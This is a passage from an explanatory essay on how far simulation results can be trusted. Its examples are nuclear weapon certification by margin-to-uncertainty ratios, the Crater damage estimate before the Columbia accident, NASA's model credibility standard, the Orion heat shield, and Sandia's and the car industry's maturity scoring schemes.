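The campaign also shows that engineered systems can have this problem too. The laser and its targets were among the most carefully controlled equipment ever built, but the capsule was still an open system in the sense that disturbances that the model did not include spoiled the result.

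Extrapolation can be justified, as it was for the mass on its spring. The modeller knew which part of the model was doubtful, had a physical reason to expect a smaller error at mass 5, and tested that reason on data. When any of these is missing, "validated to a degree" describes the tests and gives little information about the prediction. The safest way to reach a new regime is to approach it in steps and measure at each one, as Livermore eventually did.

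Some predictions do not allow for that. Deeney told Physics Today that the failure was no cause for concern about US nuclear weapons because the weapon codes, unlike the fusion codes, could be tied to many past nuclear tests. This is reassuring for weapons that closely resemble the ones tested, but less so as weapons age or engineers replace their parts.

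## Certifying nuclear weapons without full tests

The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, when a moratorium on testing began. Since then, the weapons have aged and engineers have replaced some of their parts. According to the National Academies, the directors of the three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) must write to the Secretary of Energy every year to state whether the weapons are still safe, reliable and effective, and whether the country needs to resume testing to be sure.

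Sandia can separately test many of the parts it is responsible for, such as the firing system. The nuclear explosive package is harder to test. It has two stages, and the first, called the primary, sets off the second. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), a report by Congress's auditors, explains that the process is so fast, so tightly linked and so extreme in temperature and pressure that only a nuclear explosion can test all of it.

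### What replaced the explosions

The most important evidence is the archive of more than a thousand past US tests. It shows that the designs worked, but gives much less information about how close they came to failing. GAO found that only a few tests were designed to collect data on uncertainties. The instruments mostly recorded overall results such as yield (the energy released), and experimenters rarely tested a weapon near its point of failure.

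The laboratories also run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Subcritical experiments use nuclear material but never start a self-sustaining chain reaction. Lasers, gas guns and Sandia's Z machine put small samples under extreme pressure. These experiments cover only a small part of the conditions inside an exploding weapon. Engineers examine weapons from the stockpile and investigate anything unexpected. One investigation at Los Alamos stayed open for nine years.

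Simulation codes combine this evidence. According to *Use of the QMU Methodology*, a chapter of a 2009 National Academies review, the codes use four adjustable parameters, called knobs, to represent physics that nobody understands in detail. Designers calibrate the knobs to match past tests, so they are most trustworthy for weapons similar to the ones tested.

According to the same chapter, even the most advanced supercomputers of the time lacked the memory and speed for numerically converged simulations with the best physics models. Computers have improved greatly since then, and Livermore's El Capitan became the fastest known in the world in November 2024. More computing power helps reduce numerical error, but it does not correct for physics missing from the models.

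### Dividing the margin by the uncertainty

In 2001 the laboratories began to organise this evidence with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). Designers list the critical stages a weapon must pass through, which they call gates. For each gate they estimate the margin M, the distance between expected performance and the failure threshold, and divide it by the uncertainty U. They want a ratio well above 1.

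Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005) explain gates with a petrol engine in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, a review they wrote for JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. If the spark's energy is above a threshold, the fuel burns, and a stronger spark makes almost no difference. Just below the threshold, the fuel doesn't burn at all. Specialists call this sudden drop a cliff. The hand calculation for the beam assumed that the result changes linearly with each input, and that approximation is useless near a cliff. Designers therefore concentrate on keeping the design far enough above the threshold.

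The National Academies give an unclassified example. A detonator needs 100 volts, give or take 5, and the firing system supplies 150, give or take 10. The margin is 50 volts and the total uncertainty is 15 volts, a ratio of 3.3.

For a gate that depends on simulation, suppose that the threshold is 100 units, the codes predict 130 and U is 12. Then

M/U = (130 − 100) / 12 = 2.5

If the codes have an unrecognised bias and predict 20 units too many, the weapon really delivers about 110. The true ratio is then 10/12, or 0.83, but the designers would still report 2.5. If U is the standard deviation of a normal distribution, the chance of falling below the threshold is 20 percent, not the 0.6 percent they believe. As with the beam whose support flexed, more runs would not reveal the error.

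The calculation protects only against errors that somebody has thought to include. If the designers had suspected an error of up to 20 units, they could have added it to U. The ratio would have been 30/32, or 0.94, and they would have known they had a problem.

A larger margin also protects against errors nobody has thought of. If a design change raised the predicted performance from 130 to 160, the true ratio would be 3.3 even with the bias. Eardley and colleagues recommended increasing margins in some cases, and observed that the laboratories spent much more of their briefings on reducing uncertainties than on increasing margins. But changing a weapon can introduce new uncertainty, and the National Academies warn that a change that improves one margin could trigger a different kind of failure.

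### What counts as U

A ratio of 2.5 is hard to interpret without knowing how the laboratory defined M and U. National Academies' *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU* found that in the 2007 assessment Livermore took U as one standard deviation and Los Alamos took it as two. Eardley and colleagues used a third convention, subtracting U from the margin before dividing. If the standard deviation in the invented example is 12, the conventions give these ratios:

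| Convention | Calculation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Livermore | 30 / 12 | 2.5 |
| Los Alamos | 30 / 24 | 1.25 |
| Eardley and colleagues, with U as one standard deviation | (30 − 12) / 12 | 1.5 |

The chance of failure is 0.6 percent in every row. Eardley and colleagues calculate that a ratio above 2 gives more than 99.8 percent assurance if the distribution is normal, but a ratio of 2 in Livermore's convention gives only 97.7 percent.

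The laboratories also disagreed about where the threshold was. Both defined it as the smallest primary yield that would still set off the second stage properly, but Los Alamos took "properly" to mean at least 80 percent of the weapon's total yield, and Livermore at least 90 percent.

The ratio also depends on how analysts combine separate uncertainties. Adding the detonator's uncertainties of 10 and 5 volts gives 15 volts and a ratio of 3.3. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares, as engineers often do for independent errors, gives 11.2 volts and a ratio of 4.5. Livermore officials told GAO that the scientific support for their way of combining uncertainties was limited. Los Alamos officials preferred not to report a single ratio for a gate, partly because customers such as the Department of Defense might think the method more formal than it was.

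Nobody had a way to turn the ratios into a probability that the whole weapon works. If a weapon had ten independent gates, each with a 0.6 percent chance of failure, it would work about 94 percent of the time. Real gates are not independent, because a stage that barely passes can weaken the next one. An earlier review for the NNSA, the agency that runs the programme, had found no evidence that a method for calculating the overall probability existed, even in principle. Laboratory officials replied that they did not try to calculate it and only checked that each margin exceeded its uncertainty.

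The ratio also does not distinguish between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. The National Academies use an example to show why the distinction matters. If manufacturing variation causes 10 percent of weapons of one type to fail, using two weapons raises the chance that at least one works from 90 to 99 percent. If instead the designers are unsure of some property of a material, there may be a 90 percent chance that all the weapons work and a 10 percent chance that none do. Using a second weapon then does not improve the chance that at least one works. An unrecognised bias in the codes is more like the second case, because it affects every weapon of that design.

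### What the two reviews concluded

Eardley and colleagues called QMU "highly promising" but unfinished. The laboratories had briefed them on several weapons, and for most of the possible failures the ratio of margin to uncertainty was between 2 and 10. Using QMU, one laboratory found that the ratio was unsatisfactory in one component and spent money on changing the design.

They also tried to estimate how often the experts were wrong. From informal conversations at the laboratories, they guessed that about 24 of nearly 1200 tests, or 2 percent, had confounded the people who planned them. They thought this probably overstated the risk for today's weapons, which had been through more testing and analysis than earlier ones. They considered 2 percent acceptable because the systems that deliver and control the weapons fail more often than that.

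Neither argument is entirely convincing. The experts in that record could learn from one explosion before planning the next, but their successors can't. The comparison with delivery systems also leaves out the distinction the National Academies later drew between a faulty missile, which may disable one weapon, and a misjudged design, which could disable every weapon of its type.

The second review, which Congress had requested, was the National Research Council's *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties Methodology* (2009). It judged QMU "sound and valuable" but found that the laboratories had mainly computed how the codes' results change with their inputs. In practice, they did not estimate the error from the finite grid, so they could mistake a numerical error for missing physics and spend years investigating the wrong cause.

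The list of gates was also incomplete. The National Academies' *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review* reports that the 2007 assessment explicitly applied the method to only one measure per warhead, the one the laboratories assumed was most important. A Sandia representative described the laboratory as "one percent QMU-ized". The method was already useful, though. The W88 warhead has a high yield for its weight, which left its primary with a small margin. The analysis led Los Alamos to make two design changes to increase that margin.

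These findings are at least 17 years old, and the laboratories may have fixed much of what the reviewers criticised. But much of the evidence is classified, so outsiders can't easily check whether they have.

### Two laboratories, one archive

Los Alamos and Livermore both design nuclear explosives, and the government keeps both partly so that they can check each other. The team responsible for a weapon analyses it first. The laboratory then reviews the work, partly through a "red team" with members from the other laboratories and from outside. The director approves the result and presents it to the Secretary of Energy. A separate group, which includes retired weapons designers, advises the military commander responsible for the weapons, who reports to the Secretary of Defense. The two secretaries then write to the President.

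The committee wanted the laboratories to go further, with each assessing the other's warheads using its own codes and methods. When GAO criticised the differences between the laboratories, NNSA officials replied that reaching the same answer in several ways increases confidence. That is true if the methods are independent. The committee had not seen any organised attempt to compare the two laboratories' methods. Both laboratories also rely on the same archive of tests, so if the archive lacks evidence about some effect of aging, their codes may well agree and both be wrong.

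Plutonium's radioactive decay slowly damages the metal, and estimates of how long plutonium parts will last have changed after new work and outside review. In 2005, when officials estimated 45 to 60 years, Eardley and colleagues asked the laboratories to build a database of the effects of aging. In 2006, after the laboratories had studied old plutonium and samples made to age faster, JASON concluded that the plutonium in most types of weapon should last more than 100 years. By 2019 JASON was more cautious, warning that research on aging had received too little priority and urging the government to restart production of plutonium parts while studying the problem further.

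The longer estimate is good news, but it also depends on simulation. Experiments can show how the metal changes with age, while the laboratories have to calculate how those changes would affect the yield.

### Is simulation enough?

Eardley and colleagues recall three views from the 1990s. The first was that no amount of science could replace testing. The second was that neither science nor testing was necessary, because factories could keep rebuilding each weapon exactly as before. The third was that experiments and codes would eventually provide enough confidence without full tests. The second view lost support because the factories could not reproduce the original specifications, partly for environmental reasons. The third prevailed, and no annual assessment has so far led to a test.

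In 2007, NNSA's acting head told Congress that extending the life of the existing weapons would become increasingly difficult, because small changes would accumulate and take each warhead further from its tested design. The agency proposed a new warhead with larger margins, which it also hoped to certify without a test, but Congress refused to fund it for 2008.

The technical case for testing is that an explosion could reveal an error that all the simulations share. In the invented example, a test would give about 110 when the designers expected 130. That single test would expose the bias if the weapons hardly varied. But if all 12 units of uncertainty came from variation between weapons, about 5 percent of tests would give a result that low even without a bias, and the designers would need several more tests to be sure. Eardley and colleagues write that nobody knows how much a weapon's performance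 varies at random, because there has never been a series of identical tests.

They also argue that the archive could not grow large enough for confident statistics even if testing resumed. A few more explosions would give useful information about the weapons tested, but little about rare failures or other designs. But they dismiss worries about "unknown unknowns" too quickly as a way of rejecting everything except new tests, since someone can take such errors seriously and still prefer larger margins to new tests.

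In October 2025, President Trump directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The political debate since then has mostly been about issues other than certification. In the arms control podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it was unclear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile flights. On 2 November, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

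Trump said he was responding to what other countries were doing, and the United States has since accused China of setting off a very low-yield explosion in June 2020. Daryl Kimball, who opposes testing, argued in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that monitoring data on that event are inconclusive. US tests as small as the alleged Chinese one would not show whether an aging warhead still reaches its full yield.

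Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, has a different reason. *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he wants tests to find out how well modern technology would withstand a nuclear explosion. That question is about electronics and infrastructure and has little to do with the reliability of the warheads. Opponents mostly argue from the consequences. The experts in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected other countries to follow with their own tests and catch up with American knowledge. The United States has the largest lead to lose, since it carried out more than half of the world's roughly 2000 nuclear explosions.

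By late November 2026 the United States had not resumed explosive testing. In September, Russia's foreign ministry called Trump's instruction to prepare for tests a direct threat to the moratorium, as RT's *Захарова* (2026) reported. That month the NNSA set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in October that the United States and China were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites.

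### Staying close to what was tested

The National Research Council committee concluded that the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without a test if its design was sufficiently "close" to tested ones. It also asked the laboratories to find ways to quantify closeness. The size of a design change is a poor measure because, as with the water pipe near freezing, even a small change can cause a sharp drop in performance.

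The archive of past nuclear tests provides data for tuning the codes' adjustable parameters and shows that weapons of these designs exploded as intended. The evidence that the designs worked does not depend on the codes being right, but it applies less as the weapons change. An organisation without such an archive could compute the same ratios of margin to uncertainty, but would have much less reason to believe its values of the uncertainty, U.

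Experienced designers have to judge how close is close enough, and the committee warned that their number would decline. A designer who was 30 at the time of the last US test is now 64.

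## Reporting credibility to decision makers at NASA after Columbia

About 80 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the crew were in orbit, engineers used a formula called Crater to estimate the damage, and managers concluded that the strike did not threaten the flight. NASA had two weeks to decide how far to trust the estimate, whereas weapons designers have years to argue about how far to trust their codes. On 1 February, Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing all seven people on board.

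### What Crater was built for

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), Crater began as a 1966 equation for the damage that micrometeoroids do to spacecraft. Engineers later adapted it to the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside. It predicts how deep a piece of debris will penetrate a tile:

p = 0.0195 · (L/d)^0.45 · d · ρ_P^0.27 · (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) · ρ_T^(1/6))

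L, d and ρ_P are the length, diameter and density of the debris. V is its speed at right angles to the tile, V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S_T and ρ_T are the strength and density of the tile.

NASA normally used Crater on launch days to decide whether ice falling off the tank would be dangerous. Engineers had compared its predictions with tests in which they fired small pieces of ice and foam at single tiles. Nobody tested larger pieces because nobody believed debris that large could hit the shuttle.

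| | Tested or valid range | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 |

The foam had a volume of about 20 litres, 400 times that of the largest test pieces, which would have fitted in an egg cup. Its shape, density and speed were well inside the tested range, and only its size was outside it. If the other inputs stay the same, the depth Crater predicts is proportional to the diameter, so its prediction for the foam is three times its prediction for a 2-inch piece. No test had shown whether real damage also grows in proportion to diameter.

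### Two alarming predictions

Crater predicted that the foam would penetrate deeper than the tile was thick. If so, the heat of re-entry could burn through the aluminium underneath. The engineers discounted the prediction for two reasons. They regarded Crater as conservative because it had overestimated the damage in tests with small debris. It also did not account for the denser layer at the bottom of each tile, which is much stronger than the rest.

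The first reason depends on extrapolating the model's error from 3 cubic inches to 1200. Crater was conservative within its tested range, but the Board considered its precision outside that range unknown. The second reason is physically sounder, but nobody had calculated or tested whether the dense layer would stop such a large piece.

Crater did not cover the leading edge of the wing, which was made of carbon panels instead of tiles. For the panels, the team used a similar formula that engineers had calibrated in 1984 with small cylinders of ice. According to this formula, debris would penetrate a panel if it struck at more than 15 degrees. One of the foam's possible paths, which were calculated separately, hit the leading edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that it would not penetrate at that angle. Some of them were uncomfortable with this judgment,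 but the team did no further analysis of the leading edge.

In July 2003, investigators fired a block of foam at a leading-edge panel at about the speed of the original strike, making a hole roughly 16 inches across. The formula for the leading edge had therefore correctly indicated damage. The false reassurance came from the corrections that engineers made to both formulas using their judgement, not from the formulas themselves.

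### What the managers heard

At 7 a.m. on 24 January, the engineers briefed Don McCormack, who managed the mission's engineering support. They stressed that they didn't know where the foam had hit and that they were using Crater on a piece hundreds of times larger than any in its database.

An hour later, McCormack summarised the engineers' work for the Mission Management Team, without their charts. He called Crater their "official evaluation tool" and reported that there could be significant tile damage but no burn-through. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the inputs, namely the size of the debris, where it hit and at what angle, but not that the formula itself might be wrong for a piece of that size. He spent only one sentence on the leading edge, saying that the engineers saw no issue there. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, asked whether the damage would only mean repairs after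 landing, and McCormack agreed. The official minutes left out the foam strike.

The Board also criticised the managers, who asked no technical questions about the analysis. Engineers had asked three times for pictures of the wing from sources outside NASA, but the managers did not pursue the requests. The managers wanted proof of a "mandatory" need, which the engineers could hardly supply without the pictures.

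### From the accident to a standard

In 2004, NASA published *A Renewed Commitment to Excellence*, which examined how the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's findings applied to the rest of the agency. One of the report's actions led to an interim standard for models and simulations in 2006 and a permanent one, NASA-STD-7009, in July 2008. A 2016 revision updated the rules for assessing criticality, credibility and risk.

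The current version, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), has 43 requirements. It split the old credibility assessment into one for the model and one for each result. It also added requirements to assess the risks of relying on a result and to record the model's known defects. The standard covers what teams must do and communicate, and leaves the methods to a companion handbook, NASA-HDBK-7009. The handbook describes techniques for verification, validation and risk assessment, and includes an outline for a user's guide. Its latest edition also has advice on AI models.

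### Deciding what a model may be used for

The team first assesses criticality, NASA's equivalent of model risk in the medical-device standard. It grades the consequence of the decision from negligible to catastrophic, and the model's influence on the decision from 1 (observations of the real system dominate) to 5 (the simulation is the only information). Columbia's foam strike would have been near the top of both scales, because lives were at stake and nobody could see the damage.

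Before building a model, the team records the model's intended use. After testing it, the developers record its permissible uses, which depend on its assumptions and on the ranges in which they verified and validated it. Anyone who later wants to use the model has to compare the proposed use with the permissible ones.

A team may still go outside the permissible uses if it attaches a warning, which NASA calls a placard, to the results. The placard must include the limit, how far the team exceeded it, and an assessment of the effect on the result. For Crater, the placard would have stated that the foam had 400 times the volume of any test piece and three times the largest valid diameter, and that the effect on accuracy was unknown.

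The standard also lists what a team must tell decision makers along with the result. The briefing of 24 January would have met few of these requirements:

| What the team must report | What McCormack told the managers |
|---|---|
| Warnings about exceeded limits, violated assumptions, defects and waivers, with their likely effect | Nothing about the size of the foam compared with the tests |
| An estimate of the uncertainty, or a statement that there is none | That the size, place and angle of the impact were uncertain |
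| How the team arrived at that estimate | Nothing |
| Findings of any technical reviews | Nothing |
| Qualifications of the developers and analysts | Nothing, though the analyst had used Crater only twice before |
| The risks of relying on the result, and why they are acceptable | Nothing |

The team must also report how the model and the result score on eleven factors.

### Scoring Crater

Each factor has five levels, from 0 (too little evidence) to 4. For validation, level 1 requires only a sound concept that fits the problem. At level 2, the model also agrees with measurements on a similar system for at least some important outputs. Level 3 requires agreement with the real system in a representative environment, for all important outputs. At level 4, every output agrees with the real system in its real environment, over its full range of operation.

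NASA illustrates the scale only with hypothetical models. The scores below apply it to Crater's prediction of tile damage on Columbia, based on the Board's account. They are unofficial, and another assessor could score several of them one level higher or lower.

| | Factor | Question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Data pedigree | How good and how traceable are the data behind the model? | 1 |
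| | Verification | Did the developers implement it correctly? | – |
| | Validation | How well does it agree with measurements? | 2 |
| | Technical review | Who reviewed it, and how independently? | – |
| | Management | How well did the developers control their work? | – |
| Result | Use assessment | Does this use match the permissible and earlier ones? | 0 |
| | Input pedigree | How good and how traceable are the inputs? | 1 |
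| | Uncertainty | Has the team found the sources of uncertainty and computed their effect? | 1 |
| | Robustness | How well does the team know which inputs the result is sensitive to? | 2 |
| | Technical review | Who reviewed the analysis, and how independently? | 1 |
| | Management | How well did the users control their work? | – |

A dash means the Board's account gives too little information for a score. A team with no evidence for a factor would have to enter 0.

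Crater gets a 2 for validation because it had passed tests with small debris on real tiles. The size of Columbia's foam lowers only its score for use. Scoring validation and use separately is the main benefit of the 2024 revision. Crater gets a 0 for use because level 1 requires that whatever the model leaves out be acceptable for the proposed use, and the engineers rejected its prediction partly because it left out the dense layer.

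NASA advises against combining the scores. The seven in the table average about 1.1, and reporting only that average would hide that Crater was unsuitable for this use.

Some of the definitions are lenient. Agreement with measurements requires at least that the uncertainty ranges of the model and the data overlap, which is easier to achieve when the ranges are wide. A more detailed simulation can replace measurements if it meets the conditions for the same level. A use can also reach level 3 outside the validated range if it stays within the verified range and differs only slightly from earlier uses. The results would still need a placard, but past use is a poor substitute for measurement if nobody checked the accuracy of the earlier results.

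### Why there is no minimum score

NASA's standard requires teams to verify and validate their models, but it does not specify how thoroughly they must do so or what level of credibility a model must reach. Each programme chooses its own targets, and the team reports where it fell short of them.

NASA's models range from quick formulas to simulations of whole spacecraft, so a minimum score for all of them would be hard to set. A minimum could also do harm in an emergency. In January 2003, it might have ruled out Crater and left the engineers without a better tool, since NASA and Boeing had not approved the more general impact codes for this purpose. Reporting the low scores would have kept the estimate available and given the engineers a strong argument for taking pictures of the wing.

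But disclosure only works if the people who receive it act on it. The managers heard that there was a lot of uncertainty, but nobody asked how it affected the conclusion. A team can also comply by stating that it has no estimate of the uncertainty, which is honest but leaves the manager to guess how large it is.

Reporting dissenting opinions is only a recommendation, which is surprising given this history. During the flight, Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the shuttle's thermal protection, drafted an email calling the refusal to seek pictures "bordering on irresponsible". He never sent it because he did not want to bypass the chain of command. A requirement to report dissent might have given him a way to raise the objection.

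NASA highly recommends the standard for models that support critical decisions, but it is compulsory only when a programme's directives or a contract require it. Even then, a programme can drop or change individual requirements if the agency's technical authority approves.

### A heat shield that did worse in milder heat

In December 2022, NASA's Orion capsule returned from Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon. Charred material had broken off its heat shield in 103 places, which neither the models nor the ground tests had predicted.

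The shield consists of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a resin with silica fibres and tiny glass spheres. Marín (2026) explains in *Artemisa II* that heat turns the resin into a charred crust and gases, and the gases carry away much of the heat as they escape through the crust. The Avcoat in these blocks was less porous than expected, so gas collected inside and broke off large pieces.

NASA had tested the material on the ground, but at higher heating rates than the capsule met in flight. In December 2024, the agency explained that the heating in those tests had produced a porous crust, which let gas escape. The milder heating in flight still produced gas but formed the crust more slowly, so pressure rose until the material cracked.

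The material survived a harsh test but not a milder one, because the milder conditions allowed a different process to take over. A placard would not have helped, since it covers only limits that the team knows it has exceeded. The validation scale is more useful here because its top level requires comparisons over the whole range of operation, including the mildest conditions.

For Artemis II, which carried four astronauts, NASA kept the same type of shield and changed the re-entry path. On Artemis I, the capsule had dipped into the atmosphere, risen and then descended again. The new path had two heating peaks that were less pronounced, and NASA planned to cut the time at high temperature from 20 minutes to 13 so that less gas would build up. Critics objected to flying a crew with this shield. One of them, the former astronaut Charles Camarda, doubted that NASA understood the damage well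 enough to predict it.

The capsule landed safely on 10 April 2026, after entering the atmosphere at almost 11 kilometres per second. In October, NASA (2026) announced that the heat shield had performed as expected. Marín reports that the shield lost material in nine places, compared with 103 on Artemis I, and had none of the earlier erosion around the bolts that attached the capsule to its service module.

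NASA changed the re-entry for a stated physical reason and the damage fell roughly tenfold, which is good evidence for its explanation. It is weaker evidence that NASA can predict the amount of damage. Showing that would require comparing the shield's actual loss of material with a forecast made before the flight.

A safe landing by itself is weak evidence that foam loss is safe. Foam had come off the same part of the shuttle's tank on at least six earlier flights, and all six landed safely. Even if each loss had a 39 percent chance of destroying the shuttle, six safe landings in a row would happen about one time in twenty. These landings therefore could not rule out a very high risk, yet the Board found that NASA's engineers and managers worried less about foam after each one.

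## Scoring the maturity of a simulation

Sandia National Laboratories published its own scoring scheme in October 2007, nine months before NASA's permanent standard. Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007) report in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* that they had tried earlier scales but could not tell whether the scores described the work behind a simulation or the quality of its results.

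Their Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM) covers only the work. Assessors score six elements from 0 to 3:

| Element | Level 0 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric fidelity | Little or no detail | Every component as built, including gaps and fasteners |
| Physics fidelity | Curves fitted to data, or models of unknown form | Physics-based models that affect each other in both directions and need little calibration |
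| Code verification | Minimal testing | Order tests of all important algorithms |
| Solution verification | Numerical error unknown or large | Error small for all important outputs, and other analysts have reproduced the important runs |
| Validation | Few comparisons with measurements, if any | Measured accuracy of all important outputs, in conditions directly relevant to the application |
| Uncertainty quantification | No uncertainties considered | Aleatory and epistemic uncertainties treated separately, with a full sensitivity analysis |

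At level 0 the team relies on its own judgement. Level 1 requires some informal checking, and level 2 requires some formal checking and peer review. Level 3 requires independent reviewers to formally check nearly everything. A team that has met only some of a level's requirements can claim a fractional score, such as 1.5.

The people who know an element best should score it without considering what the project requires. The project then sets the required levels according to how the simulation will be used. Level 0 is often enough for a first exploratory study, while level 3 suits a decision to certify a dangerous system based mainly on simulation.

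### From gaps to spending

The scores below are an example from Oberkampf and colleagues. To illustrate them, suppose a team is simulating the fall of a welded steel container to find the peak strain in the welds.

| Element | What the team has done | Score | Required | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric fidelity | Modelled the walls and lid, but not the bolts | 1 | 2 | Yellow |
| Physics fidelity | Used physics-based models, calibrated on samples and smaller structures | 2 | 2 | Green |
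| Code verification | Managed the software properly and compared some results with known solutions | 1 | 1 | Green |
| Solution verification | Used a single mesh | 0 | 2 | Pink |
| Validation | Compared the model with a drop test of a different container | 1 | 2 | Yellow |
| Uncertainty quantification | Ran the simulation once, with the expected inputs | 0 | 3 | Red |

Uncertainty quantification has the largest gap, but the team should spend money on solution verification first. The PCMM does not allow a score for validation or uncertainty quantification more than two levels above the lower of the two verification scores, so the team can't reach 3 for uncertainty until solution verification reaches 1. Also, if the team ran hundreds of samples now and a finer mesh later changed the strain, it would have to run them all again. For the same reason, it should add the bolts before sampling.

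The validation gap is only one level, but the team should book a drop test of the right container immediately, because experiments take a long time to prepare. One of the most common and damaging problems in Sandia's simulation programme was that the computing and the experiments were not synchronised.

The two-level rule is lenient. It has no effect once both verification scores reach 1, and a team that scores 0 on both can still claim a 2 for validation. In that case, an undetected numerical error could be cancelling an error in the physics, as in the clamped beam example.

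### One level for the whole simulation

Manufacturers in the car industry want a simpler assessment. Three members of the industry association prostep ivip, including the parts suppliers Bosch and ZF, wrote its white paper *Simulation Credibility Assessment* (2025). It assigns each simulation one of four credibility levels according to its purpose. Level 1 is for comparing early design ideas, level 2 for quantitative predictions that prepare for physical tests, level 3 for evaluating a design with fewer tests, and level 4 for replacing tests.

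Each level has minimum requirements for the company's processes, for verification, and for validation and uncertainty. (Companies set their own rules for the fourth factor, staff qualifications.) A simulation has to meet all of a level's requirements, so a strong result on one factor can't make up for a weak one on another.

| Scheme | What assessors score | Who scores | Single overall score? |
|---|---|---|---|
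| PCMM | Six elements, 0 to 3 | People who know each element in detail | Advised against |
| NASA | Eleven factors for the model and the result, 0 to 4 | The team, which reports to the decision maker | Advised against |
| prostep ivip | Four factors, with minimum requirements | Each company decides | Yes, 1 to 4 |
| Bosch's current scheme | Up to 15 activities, a to d | The assessors, but the decision maker judges the remaining risk | Not yet, but planned |

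A simple model can reach a good level. The white paper gives the example of choosing an electric motor for a car window, where a mistake would waste about €20,000 and three weeks. A very simple simulation reaches level 2 because engineers have long used it successfully for this task.

However, two simulations can get the same level even when an error in one would be far more dangerous. prostep ivip gives level 3 to simulations of whether a steering rod or a windscreen wiper arm will break, because both evaluate a design. A broken steering rod can kill people, and the white paper calls for engineers to do much more work on the rod, but a manager who sees only "level 3" can't tell whether they did.

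The association wants to spare decision makers from interpreting complicated curves. It describes a company that already had simulation results for a steering system but still ran a physical overload test, because the simulation report did not state whether the design met the requirements. The complaint is reasonable, but Columbia's managers also received a short, clear summary without the engineers' charts.

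### What the numbers mean

The PCMM's levels are ordered but have no fixed distance between them, so an average of them has no meaning. Suppose simulation A scores 2 on every element, and simulation B scores 3, 3, 3, 1, 1 and 0. A has the higher average, 2.0 against 1.8. If Sandia had labelled the top level 5 instead of 3, perhaps because it takes much more work to reach, B would have the higher average, 2.8 against 2.0, although neither simulation had changed.

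Oberkampf and colleagues strongly advise against combining scores, and compare averaging the elements to calculating the strength of a chain by averaging its links. But they know that managers will ask for a single number, so they suggest always reporting the lowest score, the average and the highest. In an example with four subsystems, these are 0, 1.1 and 2. The zero is a useful warning, but it doesn't show a manager which subsystem or element is weak. Here, one subsystem has a zero for solution verification, and another has zeros for code verification and uncertainty quantification.

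The scores also do not measure how large the error is. Suppose the container team runs more simulations and discovers that ordinary variation in weld strength has a large effect on the result. Its uncertainty score rises from 0 to 1, but the prediction is no more accurate. The only benefit is that the manager now knows about the uncertainty. Similarly, a team that carefully measures a 40 percent error in its model can score 3 for validation. Solution verification is an exception because its upper levels require the numerical error to be small.

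Sandia found that users often took a rising score to mean that the predictions were improving. Oberkampf and colleagues expect accuracy to improve as scores rise in most cases, but present no data on this.

An engineer could try to turn the scores into a probability with a Bayesian network, a set of linked variables with probabilities for how each depends on the others. Suppose half of all simulations of some kind are accurate enough for their purpose. If 80 percent of the accurate ones and 40 percent of the inaccurate ones score at least 2 for validation, then such a score raises the probability that a simulation is accurate enough from 50 to 67 percent. If 60 percent of the inaccurate ones score that high, the probability rises only to 57 percent. A network for all six elements needs many such figures, which should come from a record of scored simulations and how their predictions turned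 out. Without that record, experts have to guess the figures, and the final probability looks more precise than it is.

### When assessors disagree

By 2013 the PCMM was in its third version, and its six elements were divided into 25 parts. *Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model* (Hills, Witkowski and colleagues, 2013) reviewed how Sandia was using the PCMM. The reviewers, who included Trucano, found that some of the descriptions were vague even to specialists. On some projects a single analyst filled in the table quickly, while on others a team agreed on the scores over a series of meetings.

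They then tried a revised version on four projects. A team studying the safety of weapons exposed to heat found "relatively large scatter" among its members' scores for the same item, and settled the differences ad hoc. An aerodynamics team asked whether a score of zero meant no work or no worthwhile work.

This user feedback is weaker evidence than a designed study in which several teams score the same simulation separately, but it is a reason to be careful with small gaps. If two assessors can differ by one level, a yellow cell may depend on who filled in the table.

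Hills and colleagues rewrote the descriptions, trained a group of specialists and recommended that every team include an analyst, a code developer, an experimenter, a customer and one of those specialists. When members can't agree, the new version plots the lowest, middle and highest scores, which is probably the most useful change because it lets the customer see the disagreement.

Setting the required levels was also a problem. Some customers were unwilling to do it and deferred to the simulation specialists, who could then be choosing the targets for their own work.

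### Credible parts and a doubtful whole

A car maker often builds a simulation from submodels from different teams and suppliers. Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026), in *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, argue that the whole simulation may not be credible even if each submodel is, because errors that are acceptable in each part can add up. If each submodel in a chain overestimates its output by 5 percent, and the errors carry through in proportion, the final result is 16 percent too high after three submodels and 63 percent too high after ten. Feedback between submodels can make this worse, as it did for the twisting turbine blade.

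Even the lowest submodel score is a poor guide to the accuracy of a combined simulation. The simulation can be less accurate than its least accurate submodel, or more accurate if that submodel hardly affects the output.

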